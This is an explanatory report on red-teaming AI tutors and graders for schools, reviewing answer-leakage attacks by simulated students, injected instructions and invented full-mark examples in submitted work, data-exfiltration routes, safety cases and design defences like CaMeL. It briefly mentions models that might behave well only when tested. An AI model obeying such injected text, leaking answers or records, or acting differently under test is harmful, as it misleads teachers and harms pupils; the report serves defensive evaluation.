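| Student using a tutor | The answer | Every message in a long conversation | The tutor's replies |
| Student whose work a model marks | A higher mark | One submission | Usually only the mark |
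| Outsider | Pupils' records | A file, page or email that the agent reads | Little or nothing |
| Child with an ordinary question | Help | Their own messages | The replies |

### Testing tutors with artificial students

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) compared several kinds of attacker on the same tutors. The study used 240 maths word problems from the public GSM8K collection, 60 at each of four difficulty levels. The tutors were language models whose system prompt contained the problem, its answer, and instructions to give hints but never state the answer. The prompt also included a warning that students would beg, mislead them or pretend to be stuck.

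The attacks used six techniques. In the three blunt ones, the student demands the answer, applies emotional pressure, or gives a wrong answer so that the tutor will correct it. In the three persuasive ones, the student invents a reason why revealing the answer would help, appeals to a friendly relationship with the tutor, or rewords the request to make it seem reasonable.

Zhao and colleagues wrote one set of attacks by hand, and a model wrote another. Both sets were fixed before the conversation began. In the remaining tests, a simulated student read the tutor's replies and chose its next message. All the simulated students used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The plain version had only a prompt telling it to extract the answer. A second version also wrote out its reasoning before each message. A third had two helpers, one to check each message for the correct answer and one to remove it.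 The researchers fine-tuned the last version on conversations in which hand-written attacks were used against a tutor on 1,000 other problems.

To detect leakage, a program searched each message for the digits of the answer, and Llama 3.1 70B then judged whether each flagged message gave the answer away. Llama's agreement with two human annotators was 0.81 for tutors' messages and 0.88 for students', on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Each figure comes from only 30 examples. The digit search could also miss an answer written in words.

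The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer, averaged over three runs.

| Attacker | Qwen-32B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted student | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Prompted student with reasoning | 9% | 18% | 25% |
| Prompted student with two helpers | 13% | 27% | 48% |
| Fixed prompts written by a model | 23% | 52% | 65% |
| Fixed prompts written by hand | 46% | 40% | 75% |
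| Fine-tuned student | 70% | 34% | 82% |

A school that tested only with the plain student would have chosen Qwen-32B as the safest of the three tutors, but Qwen-32B leaked twice as often as Llama-8B against the fine-tuned student.

The plain student could adapt, but it did worse than fixed lists on all three tutors, which is the reverse of the usual ranking.

The technique mattered as much as the attacker. With the hand-written prompts, direct demands got the answer from Qwen-32B 6% of the time, while invented reasons got it 71% of the time. Across all six tutors in this comparison, invented reasons worked most often (74%) and emotional pressure least often (47%).

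Three of those six were models that other researchers had trained specifically to teach. They leaked in 64% to 75% of conversations under the hand-written prompts and in 70% to 83% against the fine-tuned student. One of them, TutorRL-7B, leaked about as often as its base model, Qwen-7B, but about two turns later.

### Why the prompted student did so badly

The plain student often stopped attacking and worked through the problem. It stated the correct answer in 75% of conversations with Qwen-32B, 64% with Llama-8B and 61% with Qwen-7B. The version that wrote out its reasoning also did this, but less often. In one published example, it complains that it is stuck, follows the tutor's hints, does the last subtraction and asks whether the result is right.

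The conversation seems to end at that point. Zhao and colleagues' procedure checks both sides' messages for the answer after every exchange, and the example stops when the student gives the answer. A conversation that ends this way counts as one in which the tutor did not leak, although the tutor had only survived a few turns of polite cooperation. If S is the share of conversations in which the student states the answer, and T the share in which the tutor leaks it, then

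leakage among the remaining conversations = T / (1 − S)

For the plain student, this gives rates of about 16% for Qwen-32B, 28% for Llama-8B and 36% for Qwen-7B. The fine-tuned student stated the answer in only 2% to 4% of conversations, so its rates for the same three models barely change, to 72%, 35% and 84%.

The adjustment removes most of the gap between the two attackers on Llama-8B, where the prompted student with two helpers reaches 46% and overtakes the fine-tuned one. A large gap remains on the two Qwen tutors.

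The adjusted rates help to diagnose the problem, but they don't measure how often the tutors would have leaked if the student had kept attacking. Hard problems are overrepresented in the remaining conversations. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, the plain student stated the answer to 78% of the easiest problems and 47% of the hardest. Many conversations also probably ended before the tutor would have leaked the answer. When the plain student gave Qwen-32B the answer, it did so after about six turns on average, whereas that tutor's own leaks came after almost ten.

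The set-up is also flawed because the plain student's system prompt contained the correct answer and told the student never to state it. Some apparent solutions may therefore just repeat the answer from the prompt. The published prompt for the fine-tuned student doesn't contain the answer and tells the student not to calculate, so the two students differ in their instructions as well as their training. A cleaner experiment would withhold the answer from every student, block any message that contained it, and let the conversation continue.

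Zhao and colleagues' tests in other subjects provide better evidence for the explanation. The tutor in all three rows is Qwen-7B.

| Subject | Plain student stated the answer | Tutor leaked to plain student | Tutor leaked to fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 61% | 14% | 82% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 34% | 46% | 88% |
| Programming | 0% | 76% | 88% |

The less often the student produced the answer itself, the better it did as an attacker. In programming, where it never produced the answer, simple prompting came within 12 percentage points of fine-tuning. The hand-written prompts succeeded about 75% of the time in both maths and programming, so the tutor was probably not much weaker in programming, even though a tutor that explains code step by step can end up writing the whole program.

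### A weak prompt and a weak model

The plain student was also at a disadvantage because its prompt described only the three blunt techniques, while the fine-tuned student had learned all six, including the persuasive ones, which worked better. Zhao and colleagues tried a prompt with all six but dropped it because the student kept cooperating and asking for step-by-step hints. They also trained a version on only the blunt techniques, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives tutor leakage.

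| Tutor and attacker | Three blunt techniques | All six techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, prompted student | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen-32B, fine-tuned student | 24% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B, prompted student | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen-7B, fine-tuned student | 73% | 82% |

A fuller prompt would have closed about half the gap in the main comparison on Qwen-7B, but almost none of it on Qwen-32B, where fine-tuning was what allowed the student to use persuasion effectively.

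That conclusion applies to a small model, with 7 billion parameters. Every simulated student used this model, so the study can't separate the weakness of prompting from the weakness of the model. A larger model might follow an instruction to keep the answer secret without any training. Results from Panfilov and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker's general ability and its training both matter. The tutor study suggests that prompting a small model is a poor test and that fine-tuning is a cheap way to improve the test, since the whole project cost about $200 in computing.

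The fine-tuned student may not have learned much beyond the attacks people wrote for it, because it was trained to imitate conversations and was not rewarded for success. It beat the hand-written prompts clearly on Qwen-32B, slightly on Qwen-7B and not at all on Llama-8B.

### Two defences and a stronger tutor

Zhao and colleagues tested two ways to make tutors more robust. In the first, the tutor writes a plan for how to help before it replies. In the second, a judge checks each draft for the answer, and another model rewrites any draft that contains it. Against the fine-tuned student, Qwen-32B's leakage fell from 70% to 3% with the plan and 4% with the judge. Llama-8B's leakage fell from 34% to 3% with the plan and 6% with the judge. Qwen-7B still leaked the answer in 38% of conversations with the plan and 61% with the judge, perhaps because it was too weak to plan or rewrite well.

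These are large improvements for so little effort, but nobody designed an attack to get past either defence. The fine-tuned student had seen similar replies in training, because Zhao and colleagues generated its training conversations with a tutor that reasoned before replying. But its training did not reward successful attacks, so it could not learn which ones beat such a tutor. The results for the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested are a reason for caution about a rate of 3% measured under these conditions.

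As the paper describes it, the same judge checks the tutor's drafts and counts leaks. If an attacker got the tutor to express the answer in a form that this judge misses, the answer would get past the defence and the leak would not be counted. The study also did not measure the quality of the hints, so a tutor that refused to help would have had a perfect score.

The researchers tested GPT-5 only against the fine-tuned student and without the added defences. GPT-5 leaked 4.58% of the time, which would be 11 of the 240 problems. The open models leaked much more often, including Qwen-72B, which leaked in 80% of conversations. But the attacker was a far less capable model than GPT-5, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger attacker, or a clever student, could extract.

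GPT-5 also gave some very generous hints. In one conversation, it told the student that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as leakage because the tutor had not stated the answer, although the hint would have been enough for a student who only wanted an answer to write down.

### Attacks written into the teacher's instructions

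*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in the role of a teacher with 801 fixed prompts. Some were requests for dangerous or illegal help, and others were for help with academic misconduct, such as ghost-writing, inventing data or cheating during an exam. Five models complied with more than 70% of the prompts, eight with 40% to 70%, and only Claude 3.7 with less than 40%. The models complied most often with requests for help with academic misconduct. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen3 family, the compliance rate rose from 60.4% at 8 billion parameters to 75.2% at 32 billion, then fell to 70.0% at 235 billion.

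These rates are weak evidence of what a student could do to a school's tutor. Each test pairs the student's request with a system prompt that gives the teacher a mistaken belief, which justifies granting the request, and a student normally can't write that prompt. The results are more relevant to a company or teacher who sets up a tutor with careless instructions, or to a student who configures a general chatbot at home.

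The attack set is static and each test is a single message, so a refusal doesn't show that the model would keep refusing in a longer conversation. DeepSeek-V3 judged every reply nine times, and the majority vote decided the result. Its verdicts closely matched human labels on 200 replies, but it was also one of the 14 models under test. Repeated votes from one model can't correct a bias that affects every vote.

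*EduGuardBench* distinguishes bare refusals from those that explain to the student why the request is a bad idea, a difference that a success rate leaves out. Claude 3.7 gave such explanations 64.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 14.5%. Two tutors with the same success rate could differ a good deal in how useful their refusals are to a student.

### Instructions hidden in marked work

A student who attacks a grader is much more constrained than one who attacks a tutor. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, assume that the student submits once and doesn't know the model, the marking scheme or the questions in advance. They therefore tested text that a student could prepare beforehand and add to any answer. They used five models as graders and 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions, which ranged from chemistry to essay writing.

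The attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average, but any increase over the mark for the unaltered answer counted as a success, however small. In one set of questions, an automated attack raised 28% of GPT-5 mini's marks but added only 1.4% of the available marks on average. Some increases may be ordinary variation between two markings of the same answer, and marking the unaltered answers twice would show how many.

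Li and colleagues compared three attacks. The first used hand-written templates that told the grader to ignore its marking scheme or play a different role. The second, an automated attack adapted from PAIR, revised its text according to the change in marks on practice questions. The third placed 32 invented marking examples before the answer, each awarding full marks regardless of the quality of the work.

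The automated attacker was weaker and less consistent than the hand-written templates, probably because a mark alone doesn't show why an attack failed. The attacker had also practised only on Gemini 3 Flash, so its results on the other four graders depend on how well its attack text transferred.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the templates and the automated attack more than 90% of the time. In one set of questions, the templates lowered the marks it gave by an average of 6.5% of the scale. But the invented examples still raised between 20% and 72% of its marks, depending on the subject. A developer who had tested only explicit instructions might have declared this grader safe. The 32 invented examples take up a lot of space, so a limit on answer length would probably stop this attack. A teacher who opened the file would also notice the examples unless the student had hidden the text.

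Filters showed the same weakness. One detected 96% of the hand-written templates but only 6.5% of the automated attacks and 3.3% of the invented examples. PIGuard caught 94%, 88% and 78% respectively, with very few false alarms. It did much worse on office agents, where it disrupted most of the ordinary work. However, the attackers had not adapted their text to PIGuard, and the invented examples still raised 15% to 23% of marks with the filter in place. Those figures assume that a flagged answer gets the mark it would have received without the attack, which would probably require a teacher to mark it.

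Other studies also find that unprotected graders are easy to influence. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that a single inserted instruction added an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and as many as 16. The grader's prompt contained no protection against injections. According to the paper, a human marker working alongside the grader would probably catch most of them.

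*How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as graders by altering about 25,000 incorrect programming assignments with more than 20 fixed strategies and having the models mark them out of 100. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks rose by an average of only 4.7 points across all the strategies, but by about 65 points with the best one, which gives the grader the role of a lenient teacher. A student will use whichever strategy works, so the average greatly understates the risk. The paper counts an attack as successful if the mark is well above what the work deserves, and by that measure the lenient role succeeded about 88% of the time across the six models. A grader that was already too generous would also appear vulnerable by that measure, so the increase in marks is better evidence.

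### Children who are not attacking

*CAREBench* (2026) separates the risk that the user is a vulnerable child from the risk that the user is an adult who wants help to harm a child. An ordinary attack success rate would mix the two. Every frontier model it tested had serious gaps. Many failures don't involve explicit material. For example, a model might accept a child's disclosure of suicidal thoughts without directing the child to help, or encourage a child's emotional attachment.

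Red-teaming can cover hostile adults, though their dangerous requests may look harmless. Testing safety for children requires realistic messages from children. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote such questions for ages 7 to 11 and also simulated longer conversations. Hints in the message that the speaker was a child improved the models' safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age improved them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. An evaluation may therefore underrate a tutor whose system prompt states the child's age if the test leaves it out, or overrate a general chatbot that isn't normally told its user is a child if the test includes it.

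*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested whether six models refused unsuitable requests from children, and the system prompt also made a substantial difference there. A school therefore can't rely on a safety score for the underlying model and has to test the tutor with its own system prompt.

### What students do in practice

There is less evidence from classrooms than from laboratory studies with simulated students. Khoo and colleagues describe a middle school chatbot that students sometimes misused. Tompkins and colleagues provide much more data, from a university cybersecurity course. Over one semester, 309 students sent 142,526 messages to a GPT-4o tutor instructed to guide them with questions. Only 3.5% of the messages asked directly for a solution.

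That is still about 5,000 requests, or 16 per student. At least one appeared in 25.8% of conversations that tended to begin in confusion, compared with 11.8% of those that tended to begin with a specific question. But a direct request is not an attempt at manipulation, and it was one of the weaker techniques in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the 3.5% figure doesn't show how often students tried cleverer ones.

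The result may also not generalize to other classes. The students had agreed to let researchers read their conversations, which could have discouraged cheating. The tutor also didn't have the solutions, so students had less to gain from manipulating it. Withholding solutions is a sensible precaution for hard exercises, but it doesn't help much with school maths, since most models can work out the answer.

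Success rates from trained attackers probably overstate what a typical student would achieve alone. Ordinary students are unlikely to run optimisers or fine-tune models. They also log in under their own names, and an instruction hidden in an essay is lasting evidence of cheating.

But students can share prompts that work. If each of 200 students in a year group has a 1% chance of finding one, there is an 87% chance that at least one student will, and that student can send it to everyone else, who then need no skill to use it. The hand-written prompts that broke the tutors in 40% to 75% of conversations were a fixed list, and Li and colleagues reused the same text across different questions. Jain and colleagues found that saved attacks tend to keep working on the model they first worked on. This matters because a class normally shares one tutor. A developer can block a shared prompt, but may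 not hear of it until many students have used it.

How much the robustness of a tutor or grader matters depends on what else students can use. A student whose tutor refuses to answer a homework problem can paste it into another chatbot, so a robust tutor prevents little cheating unless the school also controls access to other tools, as it might in a supervised test. A student who wants a higher mark has no such alternative, because only the school's grader can award it.

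## What evidence a claim of robustness needs

A school that buys an AI tutor needs to know how much testing supports the supplier's claim that the tutor is robust. Official documents require robustness but do not define a pass-or-fail test for it.

### What official documents require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks that providers should guard against where appropriate, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not specify an attacker strength, a budget or a pass mark, so providers have to judge what is appropriate to the risk. The European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks.

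Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. An automated grader evaluates learning outcomes, so it is normally high-risk. A homework tutor that only gives hints probably isn't, but one that measures progress and chooses the next lesson probably is, because the list includes evaluation that steers a person's learning. Even if a tutor is high-risk, Article 15's rule on attacks may not cover answer leakage, because the rule concerns unauthorised third parties and a pupil with a login is hardly one.

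The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, calls for "robust protection" against jailbreaking and "sufficient testing" of new versions before release. Its security and testing standards don't specify an attacker strength, a budget or a pass mark. The document is much more precise about how an AI tutor should behave: it should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. This gives testers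 a clearer definition of failure but creates a new way to attack, since a pupil can fake an attempt.

The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests red-teaming against prompt injection and other attacks, and notes that the quality of the results depends on the red team's expertise. It sets no minimum expertise, budget or pass mark. CAISI, the NIST centre that tested agents against hijacking, made 25 attempts per task in one experiment, but that number is not a requirement.

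The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) comes closest to asking the right questions. It recommends that developers:

- state what their safeguards must prevent, and against which attackers
- describe the safeguards
- gather evidence, using third parties to collect or review it
- plan regular reassessments
- explain why all this is sufficient

The developer therefore chooses the attacker and decides what counts as enough. These principles are also voluntary and were written for misuse of frontier models, not for school software.

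A supplier could comply with any of these documents after a very weak test. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red-teaming should prioritize clear product specifications and realistic threat models over abstract ethical principles. For a tutor, that means the supplier itself has to specify the attacker, the budget and the pass mark before the test.

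### Safety cases

A UK Ministry of Defence standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer starts with a broad claim, breaks it into narrower claims that together imply it, and provides evidence for each.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its main claim, that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a threshold, rests on three narrower claims: that only one route to the harm matters, that the safeguards keep the risk on that route low, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

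Red-teaming results support the claim that the safeguards keep the risk low. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each person gets fulfilled and how long it takes, then converts the delay into a change in risk:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p is a novice's probability of causing the harm after a given amount of time, with safeguards (p_post) or without them (p_pre). Q is the number of requests the novice could make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Suppose the novice needs 20 requests, could make two a day, and would spend 30 extra days evading the safeguards. The novice would then need 40 days to reach the same chance of success as in 10 days without safeguards. Experts estimate how many people would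 persist that long.

Time is also a useful measure for answer leakage. A pupil who needs 40 minutes to trick the tutor into giving the answer to a 10-minute exercise saves no time. But once one pupil shares a prompt that works, the others need only a few seconds.

The argument also requires red-teamers who are at least as capable as the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for successes, and give them at least as much information and money as a real attacker would have. The red-teamers couldn't own shares in the developer. The developer couldn't train the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through its normal process for fixing faults, because the safeguards might then work only against that team. A prompted attacker has no credentials to check, so the evaluator has to demonstrate the attacker's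 skill another way.

A reason to doubt a claim in a safety case is called a defeater. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a method of building the argument by looking for defeaters and eliminating them. A clean red-teaming result has at least five:

| What the argument assumes | Evidence for it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker could have found a fault | It breaks a deliberately weakened copy | It refused to attack, or the copy was too easy |
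| The judge would have noticed a success | People checked replies that the judge had passed | The answer or data came out in a form the judge misses |
| The test covered the real product | Same model, prompt, tools, filters and permissions | Data can leave through a channel that the test omitted |
| The model behaves the same way outside tests | Realistic test conditions | The model recognises tests |
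| The result still holds | No changes since the test, and continued monitoring | The vendor has updated the model |

Clymer and colleagues dismissed the possibility that a model might behave well only during tests, partly because models in 2025 didn't seem able to do this reliably enough to pass safety tests. Developers need to reconsider that judgement for every new model.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend that the red team keep working after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, the risk passed the threshold three months after the appearance of a jailbreak that worked on every request, so one month was fast enough. However, this result assumes that causing the harm takes many requests over several weeks. They say that their approach is hard to justify if a few requests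 can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-acting harms as an open problem.

A single successful injection may be enough to steal pupil records, and nobody can retrieve the data afterwards. If an LLM tutor leaks answers, however, the supplier can fix the fault within days and the damage is limited. A claim that a tutor holding pupil records is robust therefore needs two separate arguments, one for each harm.

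### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppliers can make much weaker or stronger claims than "our tutor is robust", and the evidence should match the claim.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The product resists listed attacks | A dated list; several runs of every attack on the current product; exact counts; a judge that people have audited |
| It resists a named prompted attacker within a budget | The attacker's model, instructions, feedback and limits; proof that it can break a weakened copy; an upper bound from independent trials; an audited judge |
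| It resists informed adaptive attackers and skilled people within a budget | Several different attackers who know the defences, including paid people; the highest success rate among them; a replay of older attacks |
| It cannot cause a stated harm even when the model is fooled | A list of every route to the harm; software that blocks each route; tests that treat all of the model's output as hostile |

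For the claim about listed attacks, the supplier should report how many times it ran them and how many of those runs succeeded. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harmful-output rate reported with both exact numbers.

The claim about a prompted attacker needs a positive control, a target with a known fault. An evaluator testing a tutor could make a copy of it whose answer filter misses one type of reply, without telling the attacker where the fault is. If the attacker breaks this copy in 18 of 20 independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on the copy is at least 72%. Several copies with faults of different difficulty are better than one.

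The evaluator also has to know how often the attacker breaks an acceptable target, which is harder to measure. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit for this rate when no estimate is available. Running the judge on a dummy tutor that gives only a fixed refusal also helps, because any success the judge reports is a false alarm.

To claim that a product resists informed attackers and skilled people, the supplier has to tell the attackers in the test how the defences work, and it can't average a strong attacker's results with a weak one's. The re-tests of published defences showed why both requirements matter. Even when the supplier meets them, the claim covers only the attackers and budgets in the test.

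The claim that the product cannot cause a stated harm relies mainly on how the software works rather than on how often attacks fail. It can be very strong, but it covers only that harm. For example, an AI tutor that cannot reach other pupils' records might still give away every homework answer.

### Protection by design

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the software should make it impossible for that text to trigger harmful actions.

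Limiting permissions is often the simplest way to do this. Suppose the tutor has a function that looks up marks. If the function takes the pupil's name from the model, a fooled model can retrieve a classmate's marks. Taking the pupil's identity from the login instead restricts the model to that pupil's record. The limits must also cover what the agent displays, since EchoLeak sent data out through the address of an image.

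Another safeguard is human approval, such as requiring a teacher to confirm every message the tutor sends outside the school. *Design Patterns* warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so approval works best for rare requests that are easy to understand. The agent must also not be able to switch approval off, as GitHub Copilot could in the attack Johann Rehberger disclosed.

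Separating instructions from data takes more work. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system for this. Suppose a teacher asks an agent to email Ms Khan the homework tasks on a shared web page. One model reads the teacher's request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
page = read_page("Year 8 homework")
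tasks = extract("list the homework tasks", page)
send_email(to="khan@school.example", body=tasks)
```

This model never sees the page. A second model, which has no tools, reads it and extracts the tasks. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from. An instruction hidden on the page to fetch pupil records can't add a line to the program, because the first model wrote the program before anything read the page. The hidden text could still make the second model list the wrong tasks, and Ms Khan would receive them.

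The interpreter also checks a security policy before each tool call, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. If the teacher had asked the agent to use an email address given on the page, the interpreter would have a record that the address came from an untrusted source. The policy could then forbid sending pupil data to that address, or require the teacher's approval.

CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policy. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it in AgentDojo against attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time with CaMeL's normal policy checks and never with its strict ones. The strict checks also track implicit flows, in which data affects what the program does without being copied anywhere. For example, a program that sends a message only if a pupil has a medical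 condition reveals the condition even if the message is blank. The paper cautions that complete policies are much harder to write for real products than for a benchmark.

Old attacks are a poor test of such a system. In the same study, the 935 existing instruction injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an added defence, so testing with them could reveal little about whether CaMeL helped.

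*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports another re-run of CaMeL. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but with them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Two attacks in another category also succeeded with the checks off, on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which undid the separation between instructions and data.

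Estimates of how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness differ considerably. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's performance comparable. *The LLMbda Calculus*, however, reports that usefulness collapsed with policy checks on. Different models and policies may explain some of this disagreement. A supplier therefore has to measure the loss on its own product's tasks rather than rely on a published figure.

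Newer designs try to reduce this loss of usefulness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces policies with ordinary software. FIDES can also hide selected information from the model, which lets the agent complete more kinds of task securely. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another design, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

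None of these designs solves answer leakage. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but here the user is the pupil who wants the answer. The harm is also in the tutor's text itself, so the software has no separate action to block. A filter can check the text, but a pupil might get around it. Claims of robustness to answer leakage therefore have to rely on attack tests.

### A test plan for a school tutor

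As an example, a supplier wants to sell schools a maths tutor for 12-year-olds that runs on a model rented from a large vendor. The tutor reads worksheets that teachers upload, can look up a pupil's marks and support needs, and can message the teacher. The thresholds and costs below are illustrative, and the supplier should set its own before testing begins.

The threat models for answer leakage and data theft have little in common:

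| | Answer leakage | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A pupil with a login, who may get prompts from classmates | An outsider whose text gets into a worksheet, or a pupil who wants a classmate's record |
| Controls | Their own messages | Worksheet text, or their own messages |
| Knows | How the tutor usually responds | How all the defences work |
| Budget | Five conversations of 20 messages per exercise | 1,000 attempts per campaign, with feedback from a test copy |
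| Failure | The tutor gives the answer, or leaves nothing to work out, before a genuine attempt | Any part of another pupil's record reaches someone who shouldn't have it |

The definition of leakage includes very generous hints, such as the narrow range GPT-5 gave in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The Department for Education's standards allow a full solution after a genuine attempt, so teachers should write examples of genuine and fake attempts for the judge before the test.

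**Attackers for answer leakage.** The supplier uses four:

- the hand-written prompts from Zhao and colleagues
- a frontier model prompted to attack, which sees the tutor's replies
- the fine-tuned student from Zhao and colleagues, which they propose as the core of a standard benchmark
- ten paid adults who know how the defences work

The prompted model doesn't receive the correct answer. If it states the answer in a message, the software blocks that message and makes the model continue. The exercises should be new, because the tutor's model may have seen public ones in training.

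As positive controls, the supplier tests the attackers on two weakened copies of the tutor. The copy for leakage has a gap in its answer filter, and the prompted and fine-tuned students must each get the answer to at least 18 of 20 exercises on it. The copy for data theft has a lookup function that accepts any pupil's name, and the automated attacker must succeed in at least 18 of 20 complete campaigns against it. If an attacker falls short, the supplier improves or replaces it before drawing any conclusion from its failures.

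**Sample size for leakage.** The fixed prompts, the prompted model and the fine-tuned student each try to get the tutor to reveal the answers to the same 300 exercises. Each exercise counts as one trial, however many conversations the attacker uses, and as one leak if the tutor reveals the answer in any of them. The tutor passes if each attacker gets at most 21 answers, which is 7% of the exercises and puts the 95% upper bound on the leak rate just below 10%. Pooling the attackers' results would let a weak attacker's low leak rate offset a strong attacker's high one. Exercises that differ only in their numbers should count as one.

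Because pupils share prompts, each paid adult spends ten hours looking for a prompt that works on many exercises. The supplier then tries every promising prompt on 100 new exercises, and the tutor fails if any prompt works on more than ten. Ten people are too few to estimate what share of pupils would find such a prompt. Even if all ten found nothing, up to 26% of similar people might still succeed.

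Attack tests can't provide enough evidence that the tutor resists data theft, because showing that the success rate is at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a success. The supplier therefore relies mainly on the system's design. The lookup function takes the pupil's identity from the login, a model without tools reads the worksheets, and the tutor can't load images or open links from outside the school. The tutor can send messages only to the pupil's own teacher.

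An engineer then replaces the model with a program that requests other pupils' records in every way the tools allow. The software has to refuse every request. This tests the protection without needing an attacker to fool the model first.

The supplier also runs ten attack campaigns on the complete product, some by automated search and some by security testers. The test database contains invented pupils with unique names and numbers, and a program checks everything that leaves the system for those names and numbers, including in encoded form. An acceptable tutor should never reveal a record, so if the attacker breaks the weakened copy at least 72% of the time, one campaign that finds no leak reduces the odds of a similar fault by a factor of at least 3.5. Repeated campaigns by the same attacker add less evidence.

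**Judge audit.** People read every conversation that the judge marks as a leak. For each automated attacker, they also read all its conversations on 100 randomly chosen exercises where the judge marked no leaks. If they find no missed leaks, the judge could still have missed leaks on up to 3% of such exercises. Adding this to the 10% bound gives 13%, and the confidence falls from 95% to 90% because either bound could be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion from the judge that approximates it, and the final claim should be about actual leaks.

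To check that the protections don't make the tutor less helpful, teachers rate 200 ordinary conversations with the protected tutor and 200 with an unprotected version, without knowing which is which. If about 90% of the replies are useful, the comparison has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The protected tutor passes if its measured score is at most five points below the unprotected version's. If it passes, a true loss of more than about ten points is unlikely. The supplier separately tests how the tutor responds to children who are upset or disclose abuse.

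**Stopping rule.** The supplier completes all 300 exercises for each automated attacker, even if early results look good. It may stop at the 22nd confirmed leak, because the tutor has failed by then. One stolen record ends the data theft test, and the supplier can't release the tutor until it has fixed the fault and repeated the whole test. The software, not the attacking model, determines when a search ends. After a fix, the supplier uses new exercises, because repeated tests on the same ones would gradually fit the tutor to them.

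**When to test again.** *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) recommends repeating its certification procedure after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules, rather than reusing the old numbers. A new tool, a new source of text or a newly published kind of attack is also a reason to retest this tutor. The logs can also give early warning. The Department for Education expects products to report how often pupils ask the tutor to do their work for them, and a sudden increase in one class may mean that pupils are sharing a prompt.

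Each result would support a specific sentence in the supplier's documents:

| Result | What the supplier may write |
|---|---|
| The hand-written prompts get at most 21 answers, and the audit is clean | "Within five conversations of 20 messages, the listed prompts obtain the answer to fewer than 13% of exercises like those tested (90% confidence)." |
| The prompted model gets at most 21 answers, and passes its control and the audit | "Within the same limits, the named prompted attacker obtains the answer to fewer than 13% of exercises like those tested (90% confidence)." |
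| The fine-tuned student also passes, and the adults find no widely reusable prompt | "The named fine-tuned attacker met the same 13% limit. Ten paid testers who knew the defences found no prompt in ten hours each that worked on more than 10 of 100 new exercises." |
| The software refuses every request for another pupil's record, and no invented record escapes | "In this version, the lookup software returns only the logged-in pupil's record, whatever the model requests. Ten attack campaigns found no way around this." |
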